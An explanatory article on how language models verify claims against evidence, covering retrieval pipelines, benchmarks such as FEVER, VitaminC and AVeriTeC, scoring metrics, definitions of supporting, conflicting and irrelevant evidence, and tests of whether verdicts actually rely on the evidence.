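# How language models check claims against supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

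## Checking a claim against evidence

Claim verification is the task of comparing a statement, the *claim*, with written evidence and deciding whether the claim is true, false or left unsettled by the evidence. Journalists do this by hand, and computer scientists have tried for about a decade to automate it. Recent automated systems often leave the final judgement to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The model that judges the claim, or the system built around the model, is the *verifier*. Its answer is the *verdict*, which can be True, False or Unknown. Unknown means that the supplied text does not settle the claim, so it can be the right verdict even for a well-known fact.

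*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, divides fact-checking into four tasks: identifying statements worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim, retrieving evidence, and judging the claim. The retrieved evidence can make that judgment better or worse.

### One claim through the pipeline

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the US. A system that checks this claim against Wikipedia first compares it with every page and retrieves the few that match best. Thorne and colleagues kept five, ranking pages by the words and word pairs they shared with the claim and giving rare words more weight. The page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots should be easy to find because it contains the name Rodney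 King, but the page on Los Angeles County is harder because the claim never mentions Los Angeles.

A selection step then picks the five sentences from these pages that are most similar to the claim, and the verifier receives them along with the claim. According to one sentence, the riots took place in Los Angeles County, and according to another, that county is the most populous in the country. The two sentences justify the label True only in combination.

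An error at an early step carries through to the end. Among claims that had evidence to find, the five retrieved pages contained all of it for 55.30% of claims, and the five selected sentences contained all of it for 44.22%. The verifier, a small, older neural network called a decomposable attention model, reached 50.91% accuracy when only the verdict counted, and 31.87% when a True or False verdict also had to come with the correct evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 wrong answers by hand. In 58.27% of them, the search had found no correct evidence, and in 13.84%, the verifier had suitable evidence but misjudged it. These scores are now old, but both kinds of error can still lead to a wrong verdict.

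*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) formalizes the same design. Given a claim *c* and a collection of documents *D*, the system retrieves the *K* most relevant documents, *Ê*. It then predicts a verdict *y* from *c* and *Ê*, so the documents it doesn't retrieve have no influence on *y*.

The judging step can now consist of just prompting a general-purpose model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B each claim with the same five sentences of evidence. The prompt included instructions to use no outside knowledge, to pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers, and to answer that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is not enough. Because the sentences and the prompt were the same for all three models, any difference in score comes from the models. The wording of the third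 option has varied over the years. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, offered GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMa2-7b the choices Supported, Refuted and Irrelevant. "Not enough evidence" is a more accurate label than "irrelevant" for a passage that bears on the claim without settling it.

### Natural language inference and knowledge from training

The judging step comes from an older task called natural language inference. A system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The earlier hand-labelled test sets held fewer than a thousand examples each. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a set of 570,152 pairs, made by showing paid workers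 photo captions without the photos and having them write the hypotheses. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, a sentence about puppies chasing a stick as possibly true, and one about pets sitting on a couch as definitely false. When a system checks a claim, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, so entailment corresponds to True, contradiction to False and neutral to Unknown.

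Even this simple setting needs a convention about what the sentences refer to. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if both describe the same event; otherwise they are neutral. A verifier has to make the same choice whenever a passage might concern a different person, place or year from the claim.

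Fact-checking differs from the older task because, as Thorne and colleagues point out, the system must find the relevant passage itself in a large collection. The claims are also about the real world, so a model may be able to judge them from general knowledge. It can judge whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without a caption, but it needs one to judge a claim about what two dogs in a particular photograph were doing.

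That last example comes from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026), which defines the task as estimating the probability that a claim is true from the model's internal signals, without search or documents. The paper distinguishes a claim's factual correctness from its faithfulness to the retrieved text, two properties that retrieval systems tend to conflate. A model's *prior verdict* is the verdict it gives before it sees any evidence.

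Language models can judge many claims correctly without seeing any evidence. On the development set of AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims with four possible verdicts, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without evidence. InFact, a system that ran the same model on stored web pages, reached 72.4%. The 19-point difference does not measure the effect of evidence alone, because InFact also organises the work differently from a bare model.

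Models already hold some of the information in the benchmarks' evidence. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model wrote a document about each claim without looking anything up. The researchers then checked whether the document contained a sentence that followed from the reference evidence, the passages on which the benchmark's annotators had based the correct label. The share of claims with such a sentence ranged from 27.6%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on scientific claims, to 83.5%, for GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia claims. A match shows that the model had information about the claim before any retrieval, but not that it had memorised the passage, because it could have learned the same fact elsewhere.

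### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks, sets of claims with answers fixed in advance, recur in this research. They date from 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark | Year | Origin of the claims | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 2018 | Altered Wikipedia sentences | 185,445 claims | Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Info |
| FEVER 2.0 | 2019 | Contestants trying to make FEVER systems fail | 1,174 claims | The same three |
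| SciFact | 2020 | Citation sentences in scientific articles | 1,409 claims, 5,183 abstracts | Supports, Refutes, No Info |
| VitaminC | 2021 | Revisions of Wikipedia sentences, real and invented | 488,904 claim–evidence pairs | Supports, Refutes, Not Enough Info |
| AVeriTeC | 2023 | Articles from 50 fact-checking organisations | 4,568 claims | Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence, Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking |

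For FEVER, annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims by negating them, swapping a name or relation, or making them broader or narrower. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label. Thorne and colleagues told them to be cautious and not to use their own knowledge. For example, they were not supposed to treat a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer as refuting "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships.

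Claims labelled Not Enough Info come with no passage, because the annotators found nothing in Wikipedia that supported or refuted them. Training or testing a verifier on these claims therefore requires adding some text. Thorne and colleagues tried sentences drawn at random and sentences from the page closest to the claim. In the full pipeline, with correct evidence required, the attention model scored 23.53% when trained on random sentences and 32.57% when trained on sentences from the closest page. Real searches return related text, which the model trained on random sentences tended to mistake for support or refutation.

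*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest that produced the FEVER 2.0 dataset. In three phases, teams built systems to verify claims, wrote new claims to make those systems fail, and then repaired the systems. One team changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and another wrote claims that require comparing the areas or populations of several regions. DOMLIN, the system with the best score on the ordinary FEVER test, scored 68.46% on that test and 35.82% on the claims written to make systems fail. The final dataset contains 1,174 claims, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"*.

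SciFact applies the task to biomedicine. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had annotators turn citation sentences, which report findings from other articles, into claims about a single finding. An expert wrote negated versions to produce claims that the abstracts refute. Each label describes the relation between a claim and one abstract, because judging a claim against the whole literature would require a systematic review. The scheme allows one abstract to support a claim and another to refute it, but the dataset contains no such cases.

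The VitaminC dataset pairs one claim with two nearly identical passages that call for different verdicts. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) searched Wikipedia's edit history for changes of fact, as described in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. An older version of one sentence says that spayed animals tend to gain weight, but the revised version calls this a superstition. The claim "Spayed animals gain weight" is therefore True against the first version and False against the second. Real revisions supplied 325,724 of the pairs. For the other 163,180, annotators rewrote FEVER's evidence to reverse the verdict, so some passages are deliberately fictional. A verifier that gives the same answer for both versions must be wrong at least once. Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier trained on FEVER correctly changed its verdict in 56% of such cases,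 and in 86% when its training included VitaminC.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that people really made. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions, 2.60 per claim on average, and answered them from web pages published before the claim. A second annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, gave a separate verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and claims on which they still disagreed were dropped. The fourth verdict label covers both conflicting sources and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

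All five datasets remain in use. *R2VC* (2026) trains on VitaminC and tests on FEVER, and *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* uses SciFact. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) runs a search agent built on Qwen3.5 9B on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. The same agent, run on two machines, scored 80.0% both times on FEVER, 68.8% and then 66.7% on FEVER 2.0, and 61.0% and then 65.0% on a hundred AVeriTeC claims, where 16 verdicts changed. A four-point gap between two verifiers on a sample of that size may therefore not show which is better.

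Schlichtkrull and colleagues ordered AVeriTeC by date so that a model whose training text ended before the test claims began could not have read about them. This safeguard has weakened because the test claims run from the end of October 2020 to December 2021, and current models have trained on much later text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) objects that FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC all assume clean and complete evidence, so their ordinary scores do not measure how well a verifier handles poor evidence.

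### Accuracy, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It is simple, but easy to misread when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose a verifier judges 100 claims, of which 60 are False, 30 True and 10 Unknown.

| Correct verdict | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
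| False | 3 | 54 | 3 | 60 |
| Unknown | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 65 | 5 | 100 |

The correct verdicts lie on the diagonal and total 24 + 54 + 2 = 80, an accuracy of 80%. However, the verifier labelled only two of the ten Unknown claims correctly.

The other two metrics start with separate scores for each class. *Recall* is the share of claims in a class that the verifier labeled correctly, and *precision* is the share of the verifier's answers naming that class that were correct. For Unknown, recall is 2/10 and precision is 2/5. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

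| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False | 0.831 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Unknown | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.267 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the recalls, (0.800 + 0.900 + 0.200) / 3 = 63.3%. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores, (0.800 + 0.864 + 0.267) / 3 = 64.4%. Both are well below 80% because they give the ten Unknown claims as much weight as the sixty False ones.

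Accuracy can mislead on real claims too. In AVeriTeC, 61.0% of the development claims are labelled Refuted, because fact-checkers mostly pick dubious statements. A program that always answered Refuted would score 61.0% accuracy, more than GPT-4o's 53.2% without evidence, but its balanced accuracy would be 25% and its macro-F1 about 19%.

Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy also behave differently when the mix of claims changes. If the number of Unknown claims in the invented test rises to 100 and the verifier makes the same kinds of error at the same rates, accuracy drops from 80% to 51.6% and macro-F1 from 64.4% to 50.4%, while balanced accuracy stays at 63.3%. Accuracy and macro-F1 drop because the added claims produce more wrong answers of True and False, which also lowers the precision of those classes.

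## What counts as supporting, conflicting or irrelevant evidence

A verifier may do well with one kind of evidence and badly with another, so comparing results requires a fixed definition of each kind. *Supporting evidence* is relevant evidence that points to the correct verdict, meaning the one that matches the facts. *Conflicting evidence* is relevant evidence that points away from the correct verdict. *Irrelevant evidence* gives no reason to think the claim true or false, even if it shares the claim's subject.

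### Stance and the correct verdict

A passage's *stance* is whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. A reader can work out the stance from the claim and the passage alone, but has to know the facts to tell supporting evidence from conflicting evidence.

For example, a true claim and a false claim about the boiling point of water can each be paired with three passages. One correctly gives the boiling point at sea level as 100 °C, one falsely gives it as 80 °C, and one gives only the freezing point.

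| Claim | Correct passage (100 °C) | False passage (80 °C) | Passage on freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" (true) | Supports the claim: supporting evidence | Refutes the claim: conflicting evidence | Neither: irrelevant evidence |
| "Water boils at 80 °C at sea level" (false) | Refutes the claim: supporting evidence | Supports the claim: conflicting evidence | Neither: irrelevant evidence |

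The correct passage refutes the claim about 80 °C but still counts as supporting evidence, because it supports the verdict False. Supporting evidence that refutes the claim is common in benchmarks such as AVeriTeC, where most claims are false.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses a definition from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Let *H* be a hypothesis, *E* the evidence and *θ* the reader's background knowledge. Then *E* confirms *H* if P(*H* | *E*, *θ*) > P(*H* | *θ*), disconfirms *H* if the probability falls, and is irrelevant if it stays the same. These conditions define stance when *H* is the claim, and supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence when *H* is the correct verdict. For example, if a reader lowers the probability of the 80 °C claim from 0.30 to 0.02 after reading the correct passage, the probability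 of the correct verdict, that the claim is false, rises from 0.70 to 0.98, so the passage is supporting evidence even though it disconfirms the claim.

These are the probabilities an ideal reader would assign, not those of the model being tested. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o trivia questions with evidence taken from other questions, its average stated confidence fell from 0.915 to 0.878. By the Bayesian standard, the evidence is still irrelevant and the model was wrong to lower its confidence.

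The definition also leaves open how much evidence is enough to settle a claim. A passage that slightly raises the probability of the correct verdict counts as supporting evidence, but if it doesn't settle the claim, the verdict should still be Unknown.

### Four meanings of "conflict"

Researchers use "conflict" for four different relations. A passage can conflict with the claim, the truth, the model's prior verdict or other evidence. Under the definition above, only a passage that conflicts with the truth is conflicting evidence.

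Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, a model wrongly labels the claim "water boils at 80 °C at sea level" as True. It then receives both the correct passage and the false one.

| Passage | Conflicts with the claim | Conflicts with the truth | Conflicts with the prior verdict | Conflicts with the other passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 °C) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| False (80 °C) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

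If the model's prior verdict was False, the two entries under "prior verdict" swap and the rest of the table stays the same. If the model receives only one of the passages, that passage has no other evidence to conflict with.

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a passage's stance on a claim conflicts with the verdict a model gives without evidence. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with passages that mostly come from web searches. For Llama 3.1 8B, 7.10% of refuting passages conflicted with that verdict, compared with 58.09% of supporting passages. The model had answered False to most of the claims, so a refuting passage usually agreed with it.

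The terms vary between papers. Kim and colleagues call evidence "conflicting" if it hinders the correct answer, and "contradictory" if it combines the original sentences with negated versions of some of them. The meaning can also change within one paper. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models use the text they receive, describes conflicting passages as relevant ones that always contradict the model's memory. For the claims taken from DRUID, however, a relevant passage counts as conflicting if its stance differs from the fact-checkers' verdict, whether or not it contradicts the model's memory. The verdicts were always True, Half True or False, so every relevant passage that leaves its claim unsettled counts as conflicting. These make up 2,077 of the 2,479 conflicting passages (84%).

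One of these "conflicting" passages accompanies the false claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. According to the passage, experts expect these cancers to become rarer as the first vaccinated adolescents grow older. The passage points to the verdict False, though not conclusively, so it is supporting evidence by the definitions above. Qwen2.5 7B answered False and scored 0 for its use of the passage, because the expected answer was None, the benchmark's name for Unknown. A low score on these passages therefore mostly reflects how a model treats insufficient evidence, and is a much weaker measure of whether false evidence misleads it.

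### Hard cases

The boiling-point passages are easy to classify, but real searches also return passages about a different place, person or date, or about only part of the claim.

Suppose a passage gives the boiling point of water at an altitude of 3,000 metres as about 90 °C. This does not conflict with the claim that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, because the altitudes differ. Whether it conflicts with the claim that water boils at 80 °C at sea level depends on the reader's background knowledge. A reader who knows that the boiling point falls with altitude can infer that it must be above 90 °C at sea level, which refutes the 80 °C claim. The inference also weakly supports the 100 °C claim, because it rules out values below 90 °C but not others above it. A reader without that knowledge can infer nothing about sea level, so benchmarks have to specify how much background knowledge a reader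 may use. DRUID's annotators had to set aside outside knowledge about the claim, so they would probably have called this passage insufficient.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a program that checks financial claims against evidence. Before using a piece of evidence, the program checks that the evidence and the claim have the same company, reporting period, metric definition, accounting basis, scope, units and source version. A mismatch alone does not count as a contradiction. For example, a company's revenue for one quarter does not contradict a claim about its revenue for the full year.

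Outdated passages cause the same problem. A 2015 article that lists the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union was correct when it was published. It is supporting evidence for the claim that the country was a member in 2015. For the claim that the country is a member today, it is conflicting evidence, because that claim is false and the article gives some reason to believe it. That reason is weak if the reader can see the article's date and much stronger if the date is missing.

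Benchmark labels can go out of date too. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label documents as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to a claim, then examined 50 of the model's apparent errors by hand. In 28 cases, the benchmark's label was wrong or unreliable, sometimes because the answer had changed.

Another five errors involved names. One claim was that Thomas Douglas acquired a land grant called Assiniboia. The document was about General Sir Thomas Monteath Douglas, an officer in the Bengal Army. The model chose "irrelevant", while the benchmark's label was "contradicts". The model's answer fits the definitions here better, since a fact about one man gives no reason to doubt a fact about his namesake. The document would matter only if the reader had grounds to think the two were the same person.

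A passage that covers only half of a claim can be more misleading. Suppose the claim is "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C and freezes at 0 °C" and the passage gives only the boiling point. The passage is supporting evidence because it makes the whole claim more probable, but the verdict should be Unknown because the freezing point is unconfirmed. If the claim instead gave the freezing point as 10 °C, it would be false, but the passage would still make it more probable by confirming the boiling point. The passage would then be conflicting evidence, even though it is accurate, because it makes a false claim more probable.

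Some passages settle a claim only when read together, like the two sentences about the Rodney King riots and Los Angeles County in the FEVER example. Labelling each passage separately can miss this. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* accepts a True or False verdict only if the judging model assigned the matching stance to at least one passage with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. If the model labelled both FEVER sentences insufficient because neither settles the claim alone, the program would reject the correct verdict.

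### How published instructions draw the lines

Instructions to annotators and models differ on how to label these cases. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking peer reviewers' statements about a manuscript against the manuscript itself, adds a label for partial support. The table compares its definitions with three other sets.

| Source | Same subject, but no bearing on the claim | Confirms only part of the claim | Contradicts part of the claim |
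|---|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues (DRUID) | Relevant, but insufficient and neutral | Insufficient | Refutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Irrelevant | Supports | Contradicts |
| *Peerify* | Not determined | Partially supported | Partially supported, if a weaker version of the claim holds |
| *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* | Unverified | Partially verified | Refuted, if the part is material |

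The DRUID guidelines define relevance most broadly, requiring only that a passage share a topic or an entity with the claim. Annotators had to mark an on-topic passage as relevant even if it did not change their confidence in the verdict. The passage on freezing would therefore probably count as relevant to a claim about boiling, although it is irrelevant by the definitions used here. This broad definition helps explain why only 83 of the 4,500 DRUID passages in CUB (1.8%) count as irrelevant.

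The treatment of partial support matters most for claims with several parts. Suppose a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all the alternatives, but according to the manuscript it outperforms only most of them. This claim would be partially supported under the *Peerify* definitions but refuted under the DRUID rules, because the word "all" is wrong. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support so that answers that acknowledge both sides of a dispute don't lose credit. Their prompt does not specify what to do when one document confirms half of a claim and contradicts the other half. In a test on 100 examples, removing partial support from the prompt raised the accuracy of conflict detection only from 92% to 93%, but the difference could be larger in a set with more compound claims.

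Models can also mistake conflicting evidence for irrelevant evidence. In the CUB experiments, Hagström and colleagues gave models short factual statements that they had altered to be false, and asked whether each was relevant to a sentence the model had to complete. The statements directly addressed the sentence, so the correct answer was yes. Cohere's Command A labelled 99.88% of them relevant, GPT-4.1 82.11%, GPT-4.1 mini 55.58% and Qwen2.5 7B only 10.68%. The models' explanations often treated a statement as irrelevant because it was wrong, even though the researchers had told the models to ignore their own memory.

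### Truth-based and evidence-based answer keys

To score a verifier, researchers also have to decide which verdict counts as right. Under a *truth-based key*, a verdict is right if it matches the facts, whatever evidence the verifier received. Under an *evidence-based key*, it is right if it is the verdict that the supplied evidence warrants. The keys require these verdicts for the six combinations of claim and passage:

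| Claim | Passage | Truth-based key | Evidence-based key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boils at 100 °C (true) | Correct | True | True |
| Boils at 100 °C (true) | False | True | False |
| Boils at 100 °C (true) | On freezing | True | Unknown |
| Boils at 80 °C (false) | Correct | False | False |
| Boils at 80 °C (false) | False | False | True |
| Boils at 80 °C (false) | On freezing | False | Unknown |

For a claim that is true or false, the keys agree only when the verifier has enough supporting evidence to settle it.

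When the evidence is irrelevant, a verifier's score can differ greatly between a truth-based key and an evidence-based key. Suppose 100 claims, each true or false, all come with irrelevant passages. The truth-based key marks each claim True or False, while the evidence-based key marks them all Unknown. A verifier that ignores the passages, answers True or False from memory and gets 70 claims right scores 70% on the truth-based key and 0% on the evidence-based key. A program that always answers Unknown scores 0% and 100%. A verifier that answers 60 claims from memory, 50 of them correctly, and returns Unknown for the other 40 scores 50% and 40%. No verdict in this test can match both keys, so a verifier's two scores can never add up to more than 100%.

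The case for the truth-based answer key is that people usually check a claim to find out whether it is true. An answer that follows a false web page does not help them, and an answer of Unknown leaves out useful information if the model could have answered correctly. However, a verifier can score well on this key without using the evidence. The key also depends on facts that may be disputed or may change after the benchmark is released.

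An evidence-based answer key suits people who need to check the verifier's work. An editor can compare a verdict with the passages behind it, but can't look up what a model remembers. This key also works for private documents and recent events, which a model may know nothing about, and for tests that use deliberately fictional passages, like those in VitaminC. Its main drawback is that a verifier given the false passage in the table must answer that water boils at 80 °C. People also disagree about which verdict a passage justifies. DRUID's annotators scored 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For claims from one of the fact-checking sites, they scored only 0.50.

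In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used AVeriTeC claims to test systems built on four open-weights models. In one condition, they withheld the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The systems still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. An answer key based on the evidence would mark all these decisions wrong, but the researchers did not treat them as clear errors, because models can be right from memory when the evidence is insufficient.

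When the passage is irrelevant, CUB's measure of context use gives a model 1 if it repeats the answer it gave without the passage, even if that answer was wrong. The measure therefore follows neither key, and the verifier that answers the 100 invented claims from memory would score 100%. One claim attributed a saying about talent and work to Aristotle, and the passage was about his account of people who act against their better judgement. With the passage, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer from False to None and scored 0, although its instructions were to answer None if it was not sure. Hagström and colleagues report accuracy against the fact-checkers' verdicts separately.

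### A study with both labels

*Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, a study by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues presented in December 2025, labels 138 scientific claims by whether they are true and by whether a research paper's abstract supports them. The claims come from fact-checking websites and science news outlets, and each is paired with the abstract of a paper that the original article used as evidence. Of the claims, 74 are true and 64 are false. The abstract supports the claim in 50 cases, refutes it in 28 and does not contain enough information to do either in 60.

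The correct verdict differs between the two answer keys for at least those 60 claims, or 43%. A verifier that ignored the abstracts and relied on a perfect memory would score 100% against the truth labels, but at most 57% (78 claims) against the labels for the abstracts.

The researchers tested the two kinds of label in separate tasks. In the truth task, participants saw only the claim and answered true or false. In the stance task, they also saw the abstract and chose between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". The participants were 23 college students and five models that have since been replaced. The stance accuracies below are calculated from the recall that Curtis and colleagues report for each label.

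| Model | Truth task | Stance task, no examples | Stance task, examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 66% | 80% |
| o1 | 81% | 66% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 66% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model in the truth task. In the stance task, it was 12 points behind GPT-4 when the prompt had no examples, but moved ahead when the prompt included one worked example for each label. The ranking therefore depends on both the labels and the prompt. The truth and stance percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing gives 50% with two options and about 33% with three.

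Some of the published figures also call for caution. GPT-4 correctly identified 91% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones, with 66% precision on true claims. These figures are consistent only if about 29% of the claims were true, but 54% of the claims in the dataset are true. The students were 71% accurate in the truth task, less than every model, but they may have judged a different set of claims, because their five survey sessions covered 14 claims each.

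No participant judged whether a claim was true while looking at the abstract, so the results cannot show whether a model that knows a claim is true would answer True or Unknown when the abstract does not settle it. A direct test would offer True, False and Unknown as answers to a single question and score each answer against both labels.

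## Does a correct verdict come from the evidence?

When a verifier is given a supporting passage and returns the correct verdict, it may have used the passage, a fact learned in training, or a cue in the claim's wording. Its accuracy would be the same in each case. To find out which it used, researchers withhold the evidence, remove it a piece at a time, or write claims about events that happened after the model was trained.

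### The claim-only test

In a claim-only test, the verifier gets the claim without any evidence. If it scores higher than a program that always gives the most common verdict, it must be getting some answers from the claim's wording or from memory.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the claims in the FEVER dataset without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of the claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, a leading system that did read the evidence, was only about 8 percentage points better.

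Much of BERT's score probably came from the wording of the claims. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true sentences, often with a negation. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" were labelled False, as were 90% of those containing "yet to". To find such phrases, the researchers scored each pair of phrase *w* and label *l* by local mutual information, p(*w*, *l*) · log(p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*)). This measure is high only for phrases that are common and strongly tied to one label, so a name that appears only in one false claim ranks low.

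BERT could also have learned some of the facts in pretraining. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained an older classifier twice on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which contain some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random ones. Most of its advantage over always giving the same answer therefore did not depend on that knowledge.

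The researchers then built a test in which a claim's wording does not reveal its label. For each claim and passage, they wrote a second claim and passage that state a contrary fact. "Tim Roth is an English actor" is True against the original passage and False against a new one that describes him as American. Every claim appears once with each label, so a verifier given only the claims cannot score above 50%. A BERT classifier that received the evidence in both tests scored 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary True and False claims but 58.3% on the new pairs, so having the evidence did not stop it from relying on the claim's wording.

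Careful dataset construction can remove most of these cues. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables, checked during annotation whether particular words went with particular verdicts. A classifier that saw only the claim reached 58% accuracy, against 56% for always giving the same verdict.

Other benchmarks barely test the use of evidence. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the classifier RoBERTa did better on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of fact-checked claims, when given only the claim than when also given the accompanying text. That text was not real evidence. Combining datasets can also introduce a cue to the verdict. In the benchmark built for *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, every False claim comes from SciFact and every Unknown claim from CliniFact, a set of clinical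 research claims. A verifier trained on that mixture could learn never to answer False to a claim in CliniFact's style, though the three language models in the study were not trained on it.

### Recent models without evidence

A general-purpose model not trained on a benchmark's labels has had less chance to learn that "did not" signals False. If it scores well without seeing the evidence, it is more likely to be relying on memory, although it may also be judging by how plausible a claim sounds.

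In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 label claims True or False, first without evidence and then with the reference evidence. Checking a claim in the HOVER dataset requires several facts from Wikipedia, and the claims in Climate-FEVER are about climate change. Each table cell gives accuracy without evidence, then with it.

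| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 61% | 62% → 76% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% → 63% | 61% → 81% | 79% → 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% → 65% | 64% → 82% | 82% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 83% → 84% |

The Climate-FEVER scores without evidence look high partly because one label is much more common there. The published precision and recall imply that about 72% of the claims have that label, so always choosing it would score as well as Llama 3.1 8B does without evidence. The FEVEROUS sample has equal numbers of both labels, and the scores without evidence are 11 to 14 points above what always choosing one label would get.

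A small gain from evidence can mean that a model already knew the answers or that it could not use the evidence. The first explanation may fit Llama 3.1 70B on Climate-FEVER, where it was already right on 83% of claims. The second is a better fit for Qwen3 32B on HOVER, where it still got about a third of the claims wrong with complete evidence. The gain is also a net figure. If evidence corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and makes nine others wrong, accuracy rises by only one point.

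Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well models judge claims without evidence on nine datasets. They reported PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's scores rank the claims and is not comparable with accuracy. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100, ranging from 62.8 on the multilingual X-Fact to 99.5 on Cities, a set of rule-generated claims. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 69.1 without retrieval and 76.5 with it. Retrieval raised its score from 51 to 73 on X-Fact and from 53 to 72 on AVeriTeC, but lowered it by a point on Cities, where it was already 96.

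These tests show how well a model can judge claims without evidence. They cannot show whether it uses the evidence when it has some.

### Removing the cited evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, address that question with a test called Fact Ablated Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
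2. A program deletes the cited sentences and asks the verifier to judge the same claim from the rest.
3. The program repeats this until it has made four rounds of deletions, each time removing whatever the verifier cited last.

The test uses only claims whose correct verdict is True or False. Once the list no longer contains enough evidence for that verdict, the verifier should answer Unknown.

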